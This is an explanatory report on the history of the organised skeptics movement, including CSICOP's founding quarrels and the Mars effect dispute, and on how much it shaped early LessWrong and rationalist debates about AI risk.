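# The Organised Skeptics Movement and Its Influence on the Rationalists and the AI-Risk Debate

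## What was the organised skeptics movement, and how did it work?

The skeptics are people who test claims about psychics, astrology, UFOs and fringe medicine against scientific evidence, and who withhold belief where the evidence is missing. The rationalists are a later community that grew up online around the blogs Overcoming Bias (2006) and LessWrong (2009). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, is a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence who argues that an AI far more capable than any human would probably destroy humanity. This report covers the skeptics, the rationalists and the AI-risk debate together because Yudkowsky learned some of his rules of thinking from writers the skeptics admired and then found those rules inadequate, and because several prominent skeptics later dismissed the danger he warned about.

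The skeptics' practice is called scientific skepticism. Skeptics in this sense think that science yields knowledge, and they want to protect science from imitations. Their position has little to do with philosophical doubt about whether anyone can know anything.

### CSICOP and the quarrel over its purpose

The modern American movement began with Paul Kurtz, a philosopher at the State University of New York at Buffalo, who thought that newspapers and television were passing on paranormal stories without checking them. In 1975, as editor of *The Humanist*, Kurtz published "Objections to Astrology", a statement that 186 scientists signed. The astronomer Carl Sagan refused to sign because he found its tone authoritarian. The press covered the statement, and Kurtz called a conference in Buffalo for the spring of 1976. The conference produced the Committee for the Scientific Investigation of Claims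 of the Paranormal, or CSICOP, with Kurtz and the sociologist Marcello Truzzi as co-chairmen.

Truzzi had already formed a small group with similar aims, together with the psychologist Ray Hyman, Martin Gardner and James Randi. Gardner and Randi did much to shape the new committee. Gardner wrote the mathematical games column in *Scientific American* and had been attacking pseudoscience in print since the early 1950s. Randi was a stage magician, which mattered because a physicist watching a man bend a spoon usually knows nothing about sleight of hand.

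The founders disagreed almost at once. Truzzi wanted believers in the paranormal on the committee and their research in its journal, *The Zetetic*, which he edited. Gardner thought this gave nonsense too much respectability, and liked to quote H. L. Mencken's remark that one horse-laugh is worth a thousand syllogisms. Truzzi replied that his colleagues were behaving like lawyers and had settled on a verdict before the inquiry. In August 1977 he asked for a vote of confidence, did not get it, and resigned as editor and co-chairman. He left the committee in October. *Skeptics and the "Mars Effect"* (Lippard, 1997), a chronology by a skeptic critical of CSICOP's conduct, quotes Truzzi's letter to the committee's fellows. In it he wrote that the committee's goals had included "objective inquiry prior to judgment" and that he doubted Kurtz fully shared them. The science journalist Kendrick Frazier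 took over the journal, which became the *Skeptical Inquirer*. Truzzi later popularised the word "pseudoskeptic" for people who declare a claim false without investigating it.

Both sides had a point. Kurtz had set out to counter credulous reporting, and a group that wants to influence the press needs clear verdicts and some showmanship. But a committee with "scientific investigation" in its name also promises to report results it dislikes.

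### The burden of proof, the test and the prize

Truzzi and his opponents agreed on most of their method, including the rule that whoever makes a claim has to prove it. Truzzi explained in 1987 that a skeptic who says only that a claim is unproved doesn't have to provide evidence, but a critic who says that a psychic's success came from a flaw in the experiment is also making a claim and has to support it.

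When a claim could be tested, skeptics tried to agree on the terms with the claimant beforehand. Suppose a dowser says that he can sense water. The two sides hide water in one of ten covered buckets, so that a guesser has one chance in ten, and agree that three correct answers in a row will count as success, which luck would produce once in a thousand attempts. Nobody in the room knows where the water is. The dowser confirms before the start that the conditions suit him, so he cannot easily blame them if he fails.

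Randi added a cash prize to this procedure. He offered $1,000 in 1964 to anyone who could show a paranormal power under conditions that both parties accepted, later raised the sum to $10,000, and from 1996 offered $1 million through his foundation. More than a thousand people applied. No one got past the preliminary test, and the foundation ended the challenge in 2015. A smaller skeptics' group in Hollywood offered $50,000 and drew seven applicants between 2009 and 2012, none of whom succeeded.

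This is strong evidence against people who say they can read minds or find water on demand, since they should have been able to collect the prize. It is much weaker evidence against a faint statistical effect that shows up only across hundreds of cases, because a test lasting one afternoon could not detect it.

### "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence"

The movement's best-known maxim also came from Truzzi, who wrote in 1978 that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary proof. He adapted the idea from the French mathematician Laplace. Sagan gave the line its familiar wording on television in 1980.

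It can sound like a demand for some special kind of evidence, but it is better understood as a statement about priors. A prior is the probability that a person gives a claim before considering a new piece of evidence. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To update, multiply the odds by the ratio:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

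Suppose the prior odds that a man can read minds are 1 to 1,000,000, and he produces a result that is 100 times more probable if he can than if he can't. The odds are now 1 to 10,000, so he almost certainly still can't read minds, even though the experiment was a good one. If the prior odds had been even, the same result would have raised them to 100 to 1 in favour.

The arithmetic also shows that the maxim does not rule out extraordinary claims. Three independent results of that strength would raise the odds of the mind reader's claim from one in a million to even. If one person gathered all the data and made the same mistake each time, the second and third results add very little. The maxim does not supply the prior, so two honest people may start from very different numbers and disagree about what counts as extraordinary.

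### The Mars effect

CSICOP's most damaging investigation concerned a claim about a faint statistical effect. The French psychologist Michel Gauquelin rejected traditional astrology, but he and his wife Françoise reported that sports champions tended to be born at particular points in the daily motion of Mars. As Kurtz, Nienhuys and Sandhu (1997) explain in *Is the "Mars Effect" Genuine?*, the Gauquelins divided the planet's daily circuit into twelve sectors, six between rising and setting and six between setting and rising. They reported an excess of champions born in sector 1, roughly the two hours after Mars rises, and sector 4, roughly the two hours after it stands highest. By chance, 2/12 of births, or 16.7 percent, would fall in these two sectors. A small correction for the hours at which babies tend to be born, and for the position of Mars relative to the sun, raises this to about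 17.2 percent. Among 2,088 European champions, the Gauquelins counted 452, or 21.65 percent. An excess that large would occur by chance less than once in a million tries.

A Belgian committee of skeptics had gathered a sample of 535 sports champions, partly from Gauquelin's own lists, and found that 22.2 percent were born with Mars in the key sectors. Its members objected that the baseline was wrong. Perhaps about 22 percent of all people born in those places and years, not just athletes, had Mars in those sectors.

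Early in 1976 the statistician Marvin Zelen proposed a test in Kurtz's magazine. It would compare a sample of the champions with ordinary people born at the same times and places. If the ordinary people also came out at 22 percent, the effect was an artefact of birth patterns. If they came out at 17 percent, birth patterns could not explain it. Zelen called this "an objective way for unambiguous corroboration or disconfirmation".

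The Gauquelins collected 16,756 ordinary births to match 303 champions. Mars was in a key sector for 17 percent of the ordinary births. At that rate, 51 of the champions would have had Mars in a key sector, but 66 did, which answered Zelen's question in Gauquelin's favour.

In their article of late 1977, Kurtz, Zelen and the astronomer George Abell passed over the result for ordinary people and turned to the champions instead. They dropped the nine women, split the men by region, and reported that the effect appeared in Paris but not in Belgium or the rest of France. As Lippard points out, the regional groups were too small to reveal an effect of the claimed size, so its absence meant little. The three had grounds for complaint, since the Gauquelins had not drawn their champions at random and had matched the Parisians with births from only one of the city's twenty districts. But Kurtz and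 colleagues conceded twenty years later that the choice of district could hardly have changed the baseline.

Meanwhile the same three men had started a second test on fresh data. Kurtz, Zelen and Abell (1980), in *Results of the U.S. Test of the "Mars Effect" Are Negative*, describe how two assistants took names from American sports directories and wrote to state registries for birth times. Many states refused, citing a new privacy law, so the names came in over three rounds. Dennis Rawlins, an astronomer on CSICOP's governing council, calculated where Mars had been at each birth. Of the 408 athletes, 55 were born with Mars in the positions being tested, fewer even than the 68 expected by chance.

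| Group | People | In the key sectors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauquelin's European champions | 2,088 | 452 | 21.65% |
| Champions in Zelen's test | 303 | 66 | 21.8% |
| Ordinary people in Zelen's test | 16,756 | – | 17.0% |
| American champions | 408 | 55 | 13.5% |

In *Report on the U.S. Test of the Gauquelins' "Mars Effect"*, Rawlins (1980) calculated that Gauquelin's rate predicted about 88 such births, and that a shortfall this large would occur less than once in 10,000 times if the effect were real. The Gauquelins answered that the sample was full of minor athletes and included, for instance, only 5 of the 93 members of the professional football hall of fame. They also noted that the first round, which drew on the most selective lists, had given 19.5 percent. The later rounds gave 12 and 7 percent. This decline made some outsiders suspicious of Kurtz, but Rawlins, who was no longer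 on good terms with him, vouched for the selection because nobody choosing the names had been able to calculate the Mars positions in advance.

Rawlins's quarrel was about the earlier test, though he had never believed in the Mars effect. He said he had warned Kurtz, Zelen and Abell, both before and soon after Zelen's proposal appeared, that if something was wrong with Gauquelin's list of champions, checking ordinary people would not expose it and would give Gauquelin a victory. Kurtz denied receiving any warning. Rawlins wrote in a footnote to his 1980 report that the 17 percent was "a clear success for Gauquelin" and that the three should have reported it openly.

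In October 1981 Rawlins went much further in *sTARBABY*, published in *Fate*, a magazine friendly to the paranormal. He accused the three of a bait and switch, saying they had set one test, lost it, and then judged Gauquelin by another. He also accused CSICOP of covering this up, censoring his objections and throwing him out for making them. The council had dropped him in December 1979 and removed him as a fellow the following autumn, by six votes to one with two members not voting. The ballot was so confusing that Abell said he had not realised he was expelling anyone.

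The council replied that there had been no cover-up. In *Crybaby*, a reply that *Fate* declined to print, the council member and aviation journalist Philip Klass blamed the dispute on Rawlins's wounded ego, because the committee had picked Abell over him as its spokesman on astrology. Council members said that they had removed Rawlins for his behaviour. He had written on CSICOP letterhead to the president of the University of Toronto to complain about an astrology conference, and had circulated wild attacks on Truzzi. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in the committee's defence, pointed out that the *Skeptical Inquirer* had printed both the Gauquelins' case and Rawlins's footnote. Kurtz added that the tests had never been official CSICOP projects. This was a poor argument, because Kurtz had listed both tests among the committee's projects in a 1978 column, which Truzzi recirculated.

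Rawlins was right about the science of Zelen's test. Gardner and Hyman agreed with him in private, and in 1983 Abell, Kurtz and Zelen published a reappraisal in which, as Lippard puts it, they "come clean on the scientific issues". It is harder to establish why Rawlins was expelled. Hyman maintained that the vote had nothing to do with the statistics.

None of this shows that the Mars effect is real. The most likely explanation is the one Rawlins raised in 1975, a bias in how Gauquelin chose his champions. Kurtz and colleagues report that of 453 athletes Gauquelin had set aside as "lesser", only 13.5 percent had Mars in the key sectors. If Mars were linked to greatness, lesser athletes should match the general population, at 17 percent. A lower figure is what we would expect if someone who knew the birth data had moved athletes born with Mars in those sectors into the "great" group, though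 in a sample of this size the gap is only suggestive. In 1982, with Gauquelin's agreement, French skeptics published the rules for a new test, including the selection criteria and the control group. When they later ran it, they found no effect. Critics, most notably the German psychologist Suitbert Ertel, continued to dispute the data into the 1990s.

Rawlins had meanwhile urged CSICOP to record a claimant's excuses before any future test and to leave the judging to neutral referees. This was the committee's own method, but its leaders had applied it more strictly to Gauquelin than to themselves.

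### Magazines, podcasts and the argument over scope

The movement spread beyond its founding committee. In 1992 Michael Shermer, a historian of science who later wrote against fears that AI would cause human extinction, started the Skeptics Society and its magazine *Skeptic* in California. In the 2000s younger people joined through blogs, podcasts such as *The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe*, and conferences, including those Randi's foundation ran in Las Vegas. People called this loose network the skeptosphere. Its members could now argue with each other daily, often about what skepticism was for.

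Daniel Loxton, a writer at *Skeptic*, wanted the movement to keep to the paranormal and other fringe claims that had defined its work. Kurtz had come to want "free inquiry in every area of human interest", including religion, politics and economics. Kurtz's view formally prevailed in 2006, when CSICOP dropped "paranormal" from its name, becoming the Committee for Skeptical Inquiry, and rewrote its mission to match.

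The quarrel was still going on in January 2013, when the biologist and blogger PZ Myers complained that skeptics spent their effort on Bigfoot while ignoring an unjust economic system. The neurologist Steven Novella, who hosts *The Skeptics' Guide*, replied in NeuroLogica Blog's *Bigfoot Skeptics, New Atheists, Politics and Religion* (2013). Novella had written 1,284 posts, two of them about Bigfoot. He thought that creationism and pseudoscience about medicine, climate and other subjects already gave skeptics more than they could handle.

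Novella would not rule out any subject, but he separated questions of fact from questions of value. Skeptics can examine whether a gun law reduces violence. How much freedom to give up for safety is a value judgment, and Novella thought it wrong to claim that skeptical analysis could settle it. He took a similar approach to religious beliefs. Skeptics could test a faith healer's results, but if a believer put a doctrine beyond every possible test, it was outside science and science could not prove it false.

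## How much did the skeptics movement feed early LessWrong?

LessWrong opened in March 2009, but its first material came from an older blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been that blog's main writers since November 2006, according to the history of LessWrong on the EA Forum, a discussion board for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Yudkowsky moved his posts to the new site and arranged them by theme into the Sequences. Anything that shaped LessWrong's founding ideas therefore had to reach him before 2009, though later contact with skeptics could still bring in readers and staff.

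The skeptics movement influenced early LessWrong's ideas mostly through books. After 2009 it also supplied some speakers and at least one important organiser to the community around LessWrong. Few of LessWrong's readers can be traced to the movement.

### The books

The best evidence that LessWrong drew on the skeptics movement is the reading list on its page about Traditional Rationality. The list includes Gardner's *Science: Good, Bad, and Bogus*, Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Richard Feynman's memoir *Surely You're Joking*, and Karl Popper's work on falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must rule something out. The page calls people who grew up on this tradition "fellow travelers" and adds that they are "where most of our recruits come from".

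Gardner, who helped shape CSICOP, is the direct link to the organised movement. The other three are a physicist, a historian of science and a philosopher. Popper and Kuhn had published their best-known work before CSICOP existed. Skeptics read them too, so a skeptic and a rationalist may sound alike because they have read the same books, rather than because one learned from the other.

The line about recruits has no count to support it. The definition also includes "other non-technical material on rationality", so it covers almost anyone who liked popular science as a teenager. The claim is probably true under that definition, but it is weak evidence of organised skepticism's influence, because plenty of people have enjoyed Feynman's stories without ever hearing of CSICOP.

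### What came from elsewhere

Yudkowsky's concern with AI came instead from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing and the other limits of the human body. For years before LessWrong, transhumanists had been arguing about superintelligence on mailing lists, including the Extropy Institute's list and SL4, which Yudkowsky ran. He had also helped found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The "singularity" is the point at which machines or enhanced humans become smarter than people are now and change the world in ways no one can predict.

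The institute held its first Singularity Summit, a public conference, at Stanford in 2006. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists talks that year by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, on artificial intelligence and existential risks, and by Yudkowsky, on what an "intelligence explosion" would mean for humanity. Randi first appeared at a Summit in 2010.

In late 2011, LessWrong readers described how they had found the site. Several had started with transhumanism and come through SL4 and Overcoming Bias. One had met Yudkowsky in January 2009 at a gathering for young people interested in cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Yudkowsky kept bringing up rationality and urging people there to look at his writing. At least one reader came from the online skeptic community, through Orac, a blogger who debunks fringe medicine.

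Economics blogs were another source. Hanson was an economist, and one reader had moved from *Freakonomics* to the economics blog Marginal Revolution, then to Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. The comments on *2011 Survey Results* (2011), a LessWrong post on the site's second reader survey, offer slight evidence of this influence. One commenter analysed the data and found that people who had been around longer were more likely to be libertarians, and guessed that they had come from Overcoming Bias, which leaned libertarian.

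The third large source was the psychology of cognitive bias, the study of systematic errors in how people judge probabilities and make decisions. Overcoming Bias took its name from the subject. Academic psychologists had built the field, and Yudkowsky could learn it from their papers and textbooks without going through the skeptics. When he finally spoke at a skeptics' conference, his topic was cognitive bias.

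### Randi at the Summit, Yudkowsky at Skepticon

The fifth Singularity Summit took place in San Francisco on 14 and 15 August 2010. *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010), the announcement on LessWrong, named the futurist Ray Kurzweil and "famed Traditional Rationalist James Randi" before any other speakers. The press release below it called Randi a "magician-skeptic". His talk, "Is there such a thing as scientific consensus?", was on the programme with about twenty others, mostly on neuroscience, medicine and AI.

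The label shows that LessWrong saw Randi as a respected member of the older tradition. It is poor evidence that he had influenced the site, which was already more than a year old, and conference organisers like to book famous speakers. Nor had Randi endorsed the Summit's ideas. When someone asked under the announcement whether he believed in the singularity, one commenter replied that Randi's view changed from day to day. The commenter wrote that Randi thought it likely in the long run, but did not expect it soon and doubted that anyone could steer it. Another commenter had never heard Randi say anything of the kind.

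Shermer followed at the 2011 Summit with a talk on a "social singularity". So at least two of the best-known American skeptics had spoken at the institute's Summits before AI extinction became a public debate.

Yudkowsky in turn addressed a skeptics' conference in November 2011, speaking to about 1,100 people at Skepticon IV in Springfield, Missouri. Skepticon had grown out of a student group's 2008 event with two atheist speakers, and critics had complained in 2010 that it was more about atheism than skepticism. But organised skepticism was still represented there by Joe Nickell, who investigated paranormal claims for the Committee for Skeptical Inquiry.

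Yudkowsky spoke on heuristics and biases, though *Skepticon talks* (2011), a LessWrong post that collected the videos, describes his talk as closer to a crash course in the core Sequences. He also joined a panel on death with Julia Galef, a skeptic who would soon help to found a rationalist organisation. The historian Richard Carrier gave a talk on Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating odds. LessWrong had some influence on the line-up of this skeptics' conference, because one of the organisers had become a reader at the urging of Galef's brother Jesse.

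The organiser was delighted with the result and suspected afterwards that rationalists could be recruiting more atheists, which suggests that skeptics and atheists were not already joining in large numbers. The link was also fragile. In the comments under the videos, the outgoing organiser reported that the next year's team were "not particularly interested in the LW crowd". Galef returned in 2012, but Yudkowsky did not.

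Some LessWrong readers also felt out of place among the skeptics, and two who discussed the movement in the same comments wrote about it as other people's project. One complained that the speakers criticised religion and folk superstition but not the errors of respectable academics. The other defended the movement as an attempt to improve how the general public thinks about things like astrology and homeopathy, on which people waste a lot of money.

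### Two people who crossed over

Galef is the clearest example of someone who came from the organised movement. She began co-hosting *Rationally Speaking*, the podcast of the New York City Skeptics, in February 2010 and joined the group's board that August. According to the author's note to her *Scientific American* article *You Say Embryo, I Say Parthenote*, she had also moderated panels at The Amazing Meeting, the conference run by Randi's foundation.

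Galef's other talk at Skepticon IV was "The Straw Vulcan", and LessWrong published a transcript under the heading *Communicating rationality to the public*. A straw Vulcan is a character like Spock in *Star Trek* who is supposed to be logical but is written so that logic fails. Spock expects hostile aliens to flee from superior weapons, and they attack instead. Galef argued that Spock had seen people behave irrationally many times and should have predicted the attack. Like LessWrong, she defined rationality as both forming true beliefs ("epistemic" rationality) and achieving one's goals ("instrumental" rationality). She also warned that anyone's gut feeling about whether AI would cause a global disaster had probably been shaped by fiction.

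In 2012 she moved from New York to Berkeley to help found the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which grew out of the Singularity Institute and ran workshops on reasoning. Wallace (2021) reports in *58 minutes with … Julia Galef* that her co-founders were Anna Salamon, Andrew Critch and Michael Smith. She kept her ties to the skeptics. Skepticality (2013), a skeptics' podcast, interviewed her about CFAR while she was still co-hosting *Rationally Speaking*, and the Committee for Skeptical Inquiry elected her a fellow in 2015.

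Galef seems to have become involved in both movements at the same time, rather than being trained by the skeptics and then hired by the rationalists. LessWrong was already more than a year old when she joined the New York board, and she told the Skepticon audience that she had become steadily more involved in "the skeptic and rationality movements" over the previous couple of years.

Luke Muehlhauser came to LessWrong from atheist blogging. He had been an evangelical Christian, lost his faith, and started a blog called Common Sense Atheism, where by his own account he criticised bad reasoning in atheists as much as in believers. In *My Own Story*, a chapter of his online book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, he recalls finding LessWrong around mid-2010. There he read a paragraph by the mathematician I. J. Good, who had argued that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work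 could design still better machines, leaving human intelligence far behind. Muehlhauser spent a week looking for counterarguments, accepted that such an intelligence explosion was likely, and spent the next month reading almost everything Yudkowsky had written.

He then won a visiting fellowship at the Singularity Institute, quit his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley. In the summer of 2011 the institute was asking LessWrong readers to fund his work. By January 2012, when he began the exchange published as *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he had gone from newcomer to executive director in about eighteen months.

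Muehlhauser believed that some of his blog's readers had followed him. He wrote that they had thought the singularity "pretty kooky" until they saw a writer they trusted taking it seriously. He continued to appeal to this audience in *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*, another chapter of the book, which directly addressed the "atheist" and "skeptic" communities and praised their rules of thumb as an entry point to something more mathematical. In a later guest post on an atheist's blog, he set out claims about the singularity for skeptics to examine with their own tools. Carrier recommended the post to his own readers.

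### The reader surveys

LessWrong asked its users in 2011 and 2012 surveys how they had found the site, so Muehlhauser's belief about his readers can be roughly checked. The 2012 figures come from *2012 Survey Results* (2012). The Harry Potter story in the table is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction by Yudkowsky in which Harry thinks like a scientist.

| How respondents found LessWrong | 2011 | 2012 |
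|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 1,090 | 1,195 |
| There since Overcoming Bias | 302 (27.7%) | 265 (22.4%) |
| Another blog or site | 259 (23.8%) | 23.5% |
| Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story | 196 (18%) | 262 (22.1%) |
| A friend | 121 (11.1%) | 147 (12.4%) |
| *Blogs and sites that respondents named:* | | |
| Common Sense Atheism | 18 | 20 |
| Hacker News | 11 | 20 |
| Reddit | 3 | 15 |
| Marginal Revolution | 6 | 6 |
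| RationalWiki | – | 4 |

Respondents named Muehlhauser's blog, Common Sense Atheism, more often than any other blog in 2011, and it tied for first place in 2012, so he was right that some readers followed him. But only 18 people named it in 2011, which is under 2 percent of respondents. Of the 259 who came through blogs, only 134 said which one. If the rest divided in the same way, about 35 people, or 3 percent of respondents, came from his blog. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story brought in more than ten times as many people as the 18 who named Muehlhauser's blog, and it brought in even more in 2012.

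The 2012 survey is weaker confirmation than it looks. Its author estimated that about 500 respondents had also taken part the year before, so many of the 20 may be the same people as the 18. The author doubted that the sample was representative, having met people deeply involved in the community who had not heard of the survey.

Readers who came from Muehlhauser's atheism blog did not necessarily come from the skeptics movement, either. Many skeptics were atheists, and the two audiences overlapped, but he wrote mainly about religion and philosophy rather than psychics or UFOs. Of the sites listed, the closest to a skeptics' site is RationalWiki, which debunks pseudoscience and accounts for four people in 2012. No skeptics' organisation, magazine or podcast appears among the named sources in either year, though both write-ups left out the many sites that had sent only one or two people.

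A bigger gap in the data is that the surveys asked how people had reached LessWrong but not what they had read when they were younger. Someone who grew up on Gardner and Sagan and then found LessWrong through Hacker News is counted as a Hacker News reader. The 302 who had been there since Overcoming Bias are even harder to place, because the results don't show how they had found that blog. LessWrong's claim that most recruits came from Traditional Rationality could therefore be correct despite these numbers.

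The respondents' beliefs don't show how much the skeptics movement influenced early LessWrong. In 2011 about 83 percent were atheists, and the median probability respondents gave to the existence of anything supernatural was zero. Those views are consistent with the movement's influence, but a third of the respondents were computer scientists and another sixth worked in the hard sciences, and people in those fields are often atheists without any contact with a skeptics' group.

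The two communities look quite different on cryonics. One commenter on the 2010 Summit announcement wrote that dismissing cryonics seemed to have become "the official skeptical position". In a LessWrong survey a year later, 47 respondents had signed up to be frozen, 583 were considering it, and 388 rejected the idea.

In a 2014 blog post, *Why I find LessWrong fascinating*, a physics graduate student with roots in the skeptics movement used two diagrams to compare the movement with LessWrong. Critical thinking was the only item in both. One diagram had skepticism at the centre, surrounded by critical thinking, science, opposition to pseudoscience and doubt about religion. The other placed LessWrong among transhumanism, critical thinking, effective altruism and utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall.

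## Why did the rationalists think skepticism was not enough?

Yudkowsky had two complaints about the older tradition. He thought its rules let people keep believing a bad idea until somebody refuted it. He also thought skeptics got too much credit for mocking things that nobody they knew believed. Other writers, some of them outside LessWrong, made versions of the second complaint, and skeptics had answers to it.

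### Thirty years on a bad idea

Yudkowsky's complaint about slow refutation came from a mistake he had made himself. In *My Wild and Reckless Youth* (2007), he recalls explaining a puzzling phenomenon, which he doesn't name, by supposing that neurons exploit quantum gravity, an idea similar to one the physicist Roger Penrose had suggested. He had carefully followed the rules of Traditional Rationality. He avoided anything that sounded like magic, and he made a falsifiable prediction that neurologists would find a certain quantum state in neurons. But his idea explained nothing that people already knew about the brain, and the phenomenon stayed as mysterious to him as before.

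He believes that following probability theory would have stopped him at once. The known facts were no more probable if his theory was true than if he had said "I don't know", so they gave him no reason to raise its odds. The traditional rules allowed him to believe it before anyone ran the experiment. By his account, he could have spent thirty years on it under those rules, as long as he was honest about the prediction and gave up when it failed.

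Yudkowsky was writing about himself, but his complaint also applies to the skeptics' burden-of-proof rule. People can't use that rule to decide how strongly to believe a claim while the evidence is still missing. This hardly matters for dowsing, which is very unlikely to work and can be tested in an afternoon, but it matters a good deal when a test is decades away and people have to decide what to do before then.

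In a LessWrong discussion called *What is wrong with "Traditional Rationality"?*, an admirer of Popper objected that Yudkowsky was unfair to the tradition. Popper wanted people to criticise an explanation as well as test its predictions, so a real follower of his would have thrown out a silly idea long before thirty years had passed. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky meant the simplified Popper whom most scientifically literate people absorb. They can both be right, but then the complaint applies to a popular version of the tradition and not to its best version. A third commenter explained that the older standard requires you to be able to defend your belief, while the newer one requires your confidence in it to be accurate.

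Accuracy is hard to check. One participant, who was not a Bayesian, pointed out that nobody has a good account of where priors should come from, and the "extraordinary claims" maxim does not provide one either. Yudkowsky called the Bayesian approach, as he taught it, "an imprecise art", and admitted that he would have been worse off without the traditional rules, which helped him recover from his error. A scientist may also sensibly spend years on an idea they give a 2 percent chance, if success would be important enough. So Yudkowsky was right about what he should have believed, but his argument applies much less to which ideas scientists should work on.

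### What mockery is worth

"Undiscriminating Skepticism", a LessWrong post from 2010, opens with a list of things that Yudkowsky doesn't believe in, among them UFOs, astrology, homeopathy and creationism. He argues that the list should earn him very little credit for rationality, because a careful reasoner would reject everything on it, but so would someone who had merely picked up the opinions of his friends. Disbelief in God used to be a better sign of rationality, he thinks, because it harmed a person's social standing. By 2010 atheism was ordinary in large social circles and did no such harm there.

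He proposed a test. Take claims that the skeptic's own circle does not accept. The skeptic's mockery is evidence against such a claim only if

P(mockery | claim is false) > P(mockery | claim is true)

The size of the gap matters as much as its direction. Suppose there are 1,000 strange claims and 100 are true, so each has a 10 percent prior probability of being true. Two skeptics each mock 95 percent of the false claims. The careless skeptic also mocks 90 percent of the true ones, while the careful skeptic mocks only 20 percent.

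| | Careless skeptic | Careful skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Mocks, out of 900 false claims | 855 | 855 |
| Mocks, out of 100 true claims | 90 | 20 |
| Chance that a claim is true if the skeptic mocks it | 9.5% | 2.3% |
| Chance that a claim is true if the skeptic spares it | 18% | 64% |

Mockery from the careless skeptic lowers a claim's probability only from 10 percent to about 9.5 percent, while mockery from the careful skeptic lowers it to about 2.3 percent. The bottom row shows an even larger difference. When the careful skeptic declines to mock a claim, it becomes more likely true than false. But an audience that had only seen the two skeptics attack astrology could not tell which one was careful.

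The inequality is correct, since it only restates what evidence is. Applying it to real people is harder, because you have to know which odd claims are true before you can say how often a skeptic mocks the true ones. Yudkowsky thought that Shermer "blew it" by mocking molecular nanotechnology, the proposal to build machines that work atom by atom, and that the magicians Penn and Teller did the same by mocking cryonics on their television show. He gave Richard Dawkins a great deal of credit for taking seriously the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. None of these questions was settled, so his judgments of these skeptics depended on his own opinions. He acknowledged this, telling readers that they might not trust him about the examples.

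Yudkowsky's complaint about Shermer probably refers to a magazine column, *Nano Nonsense & Cryonics*. Shermer (2001) wrote there that he was glad some scientists were working on the problem of mortality, but that cryonics as transhumanists practised it was "uncomfortably close to religion". Yudkowsky had some reason to object, because the comparison has no bearing on whether future machines could repair a frozen brain.

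He went too far, though, in suggesting that a skeptic who mocks one well-supported odd idea no longer deserves any attention. Even the careful skeptic in the table mocks 20 true claims in 100. The careless skeptic mocks 90, which makes him 4.5 times as likely to mock any given true claim. One such mistake is therefore useful evidence that a skeptic is careless, but it falls well short of proof.

He also ended with a concession that some of his admirers could have given more weight. People use bad skeptical arguments against false beliefs as well as true ones, so exposing a bad argument is no evidence that the belief it attacks is right. A belief that a careless skeptic attacks still has a 90 percent chance of being false.

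### AI and homeopathy

Yudkowsky's main example of skepticism going wrong was the view that artificial intelligence belongs in the same category as homeopathy because nobody had demonstrated either. He thought the missing evidence meant different things in the two cases. If homeopathy works, controlled trials should be able to show it now, but thinking machines could be possible even if nobody in 2010 knew how to build one.

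Suppose, using made-up numbers, that we start with a 50 percent probability that homeopathy works and a 50 percent probability that thinking machines are possible. Suppose also that if homeopathy worked, good trials would have had a 95 percent chance of showing it by now. They haven't, so the probability that it works drops to about 5 percent. For thinking machines, suppose that if they were possible, there was only a 5 percent chance that somebody would have built one by 2010. Nobody had, so the probability that they are possible drops only to about 49 percent.

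The two claims also differ in how well they fit with the rest of science. Homeopathy could work only if physics and chemistry had missed something large. With AI, the surprise would be a proof that machines cannot think, because it would mean that brains do something no physical mechanism can copy. A skeptic who dismissed AI as science fiction was therefore committed, perhaps without noticing, to the view that there is something mysterious about the human mind.

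This argument was good in 2010 and has held up, now that AI systems reason, write software and prove theorems. But it supports only the claim that AI is possible. Someone could accept everything Yudkowsky wrote here and still doubt that AI would be dangerous.

### Do easy targets make people overconfident?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the best-known writers in the LessWrong community, thought that debunking could do harm even when the debunker was right. In "The Cowpox of Doubt" (2014), on his blog Slate Star Codex, he wrote that he cringed when people brought up the stupidity of creationists and moon-landing deniers. He argued that such examples teach an audience that false beliefs are obvious and that other people hold them. He thought the purpose of studying rationality was to find out where you yourself might be wrong.

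His example was homeopathy. Dozens of studies have found it effective, including large double-blind trials, and some appeared in *The Lancet*, yet people say that no such study exists. Homeopathy is still false, and anyone who ignores those studies will come to no harm. But a person who gets used to dismissing inconvenient studies, and to distrusting anyone who urges a second look, will do the same on subjects where the answer isn't known in advance. A commenter objected that "no evidence" ordinarily means "no good evidence". Alexander replied that the flaws in the favourable trials are often subtle, and that it is easy to call a study good because it reached the right answer.

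The title refers to inoculation. Psychologists have found that people who hear several weak arguments against something they believe become harder to persuade with strong ones. Alexander feared that repeated exposure to theories about lizard people and moon hoaxes would inoculate people against doubt in general. This is a stretch, because the effect he describes is much narrower and would only make someone who had heard bad arguments for homeopathy resist better ones. He offered no evidence that debunkers are more overconfident than other people.

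John Horgan, a science journalist, made a similar complaint to the skeptics at a New York conference in May 2016, in a speech published as *Dear "Skeptics," Bash Homeopathy and Bigfoot Less, Mammograms and War More*. He told them that they had become a tribe. He said they attacked "soft targets" such as Bigfoot, whose believers ignored them, and neglected "hard targets", by which he meant doubtful claims from respected scientists and institutions. On mammograms, for instance, he said that for every woman whose life the test extends, up to 33 receive unnecessary treatment.

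Horgan agreed with the rationalists that skeptics pick easy targets, but he disagreed about which hard ones deserve attention. His own list included the singularity, which he called "an apocalyptic cult". Yudkowsky had praised Dawkins for open-mindedness about physics, while Horgan accused Dawkins of overpraising a physicist's book about the origin of the universe out of hatred for religion.

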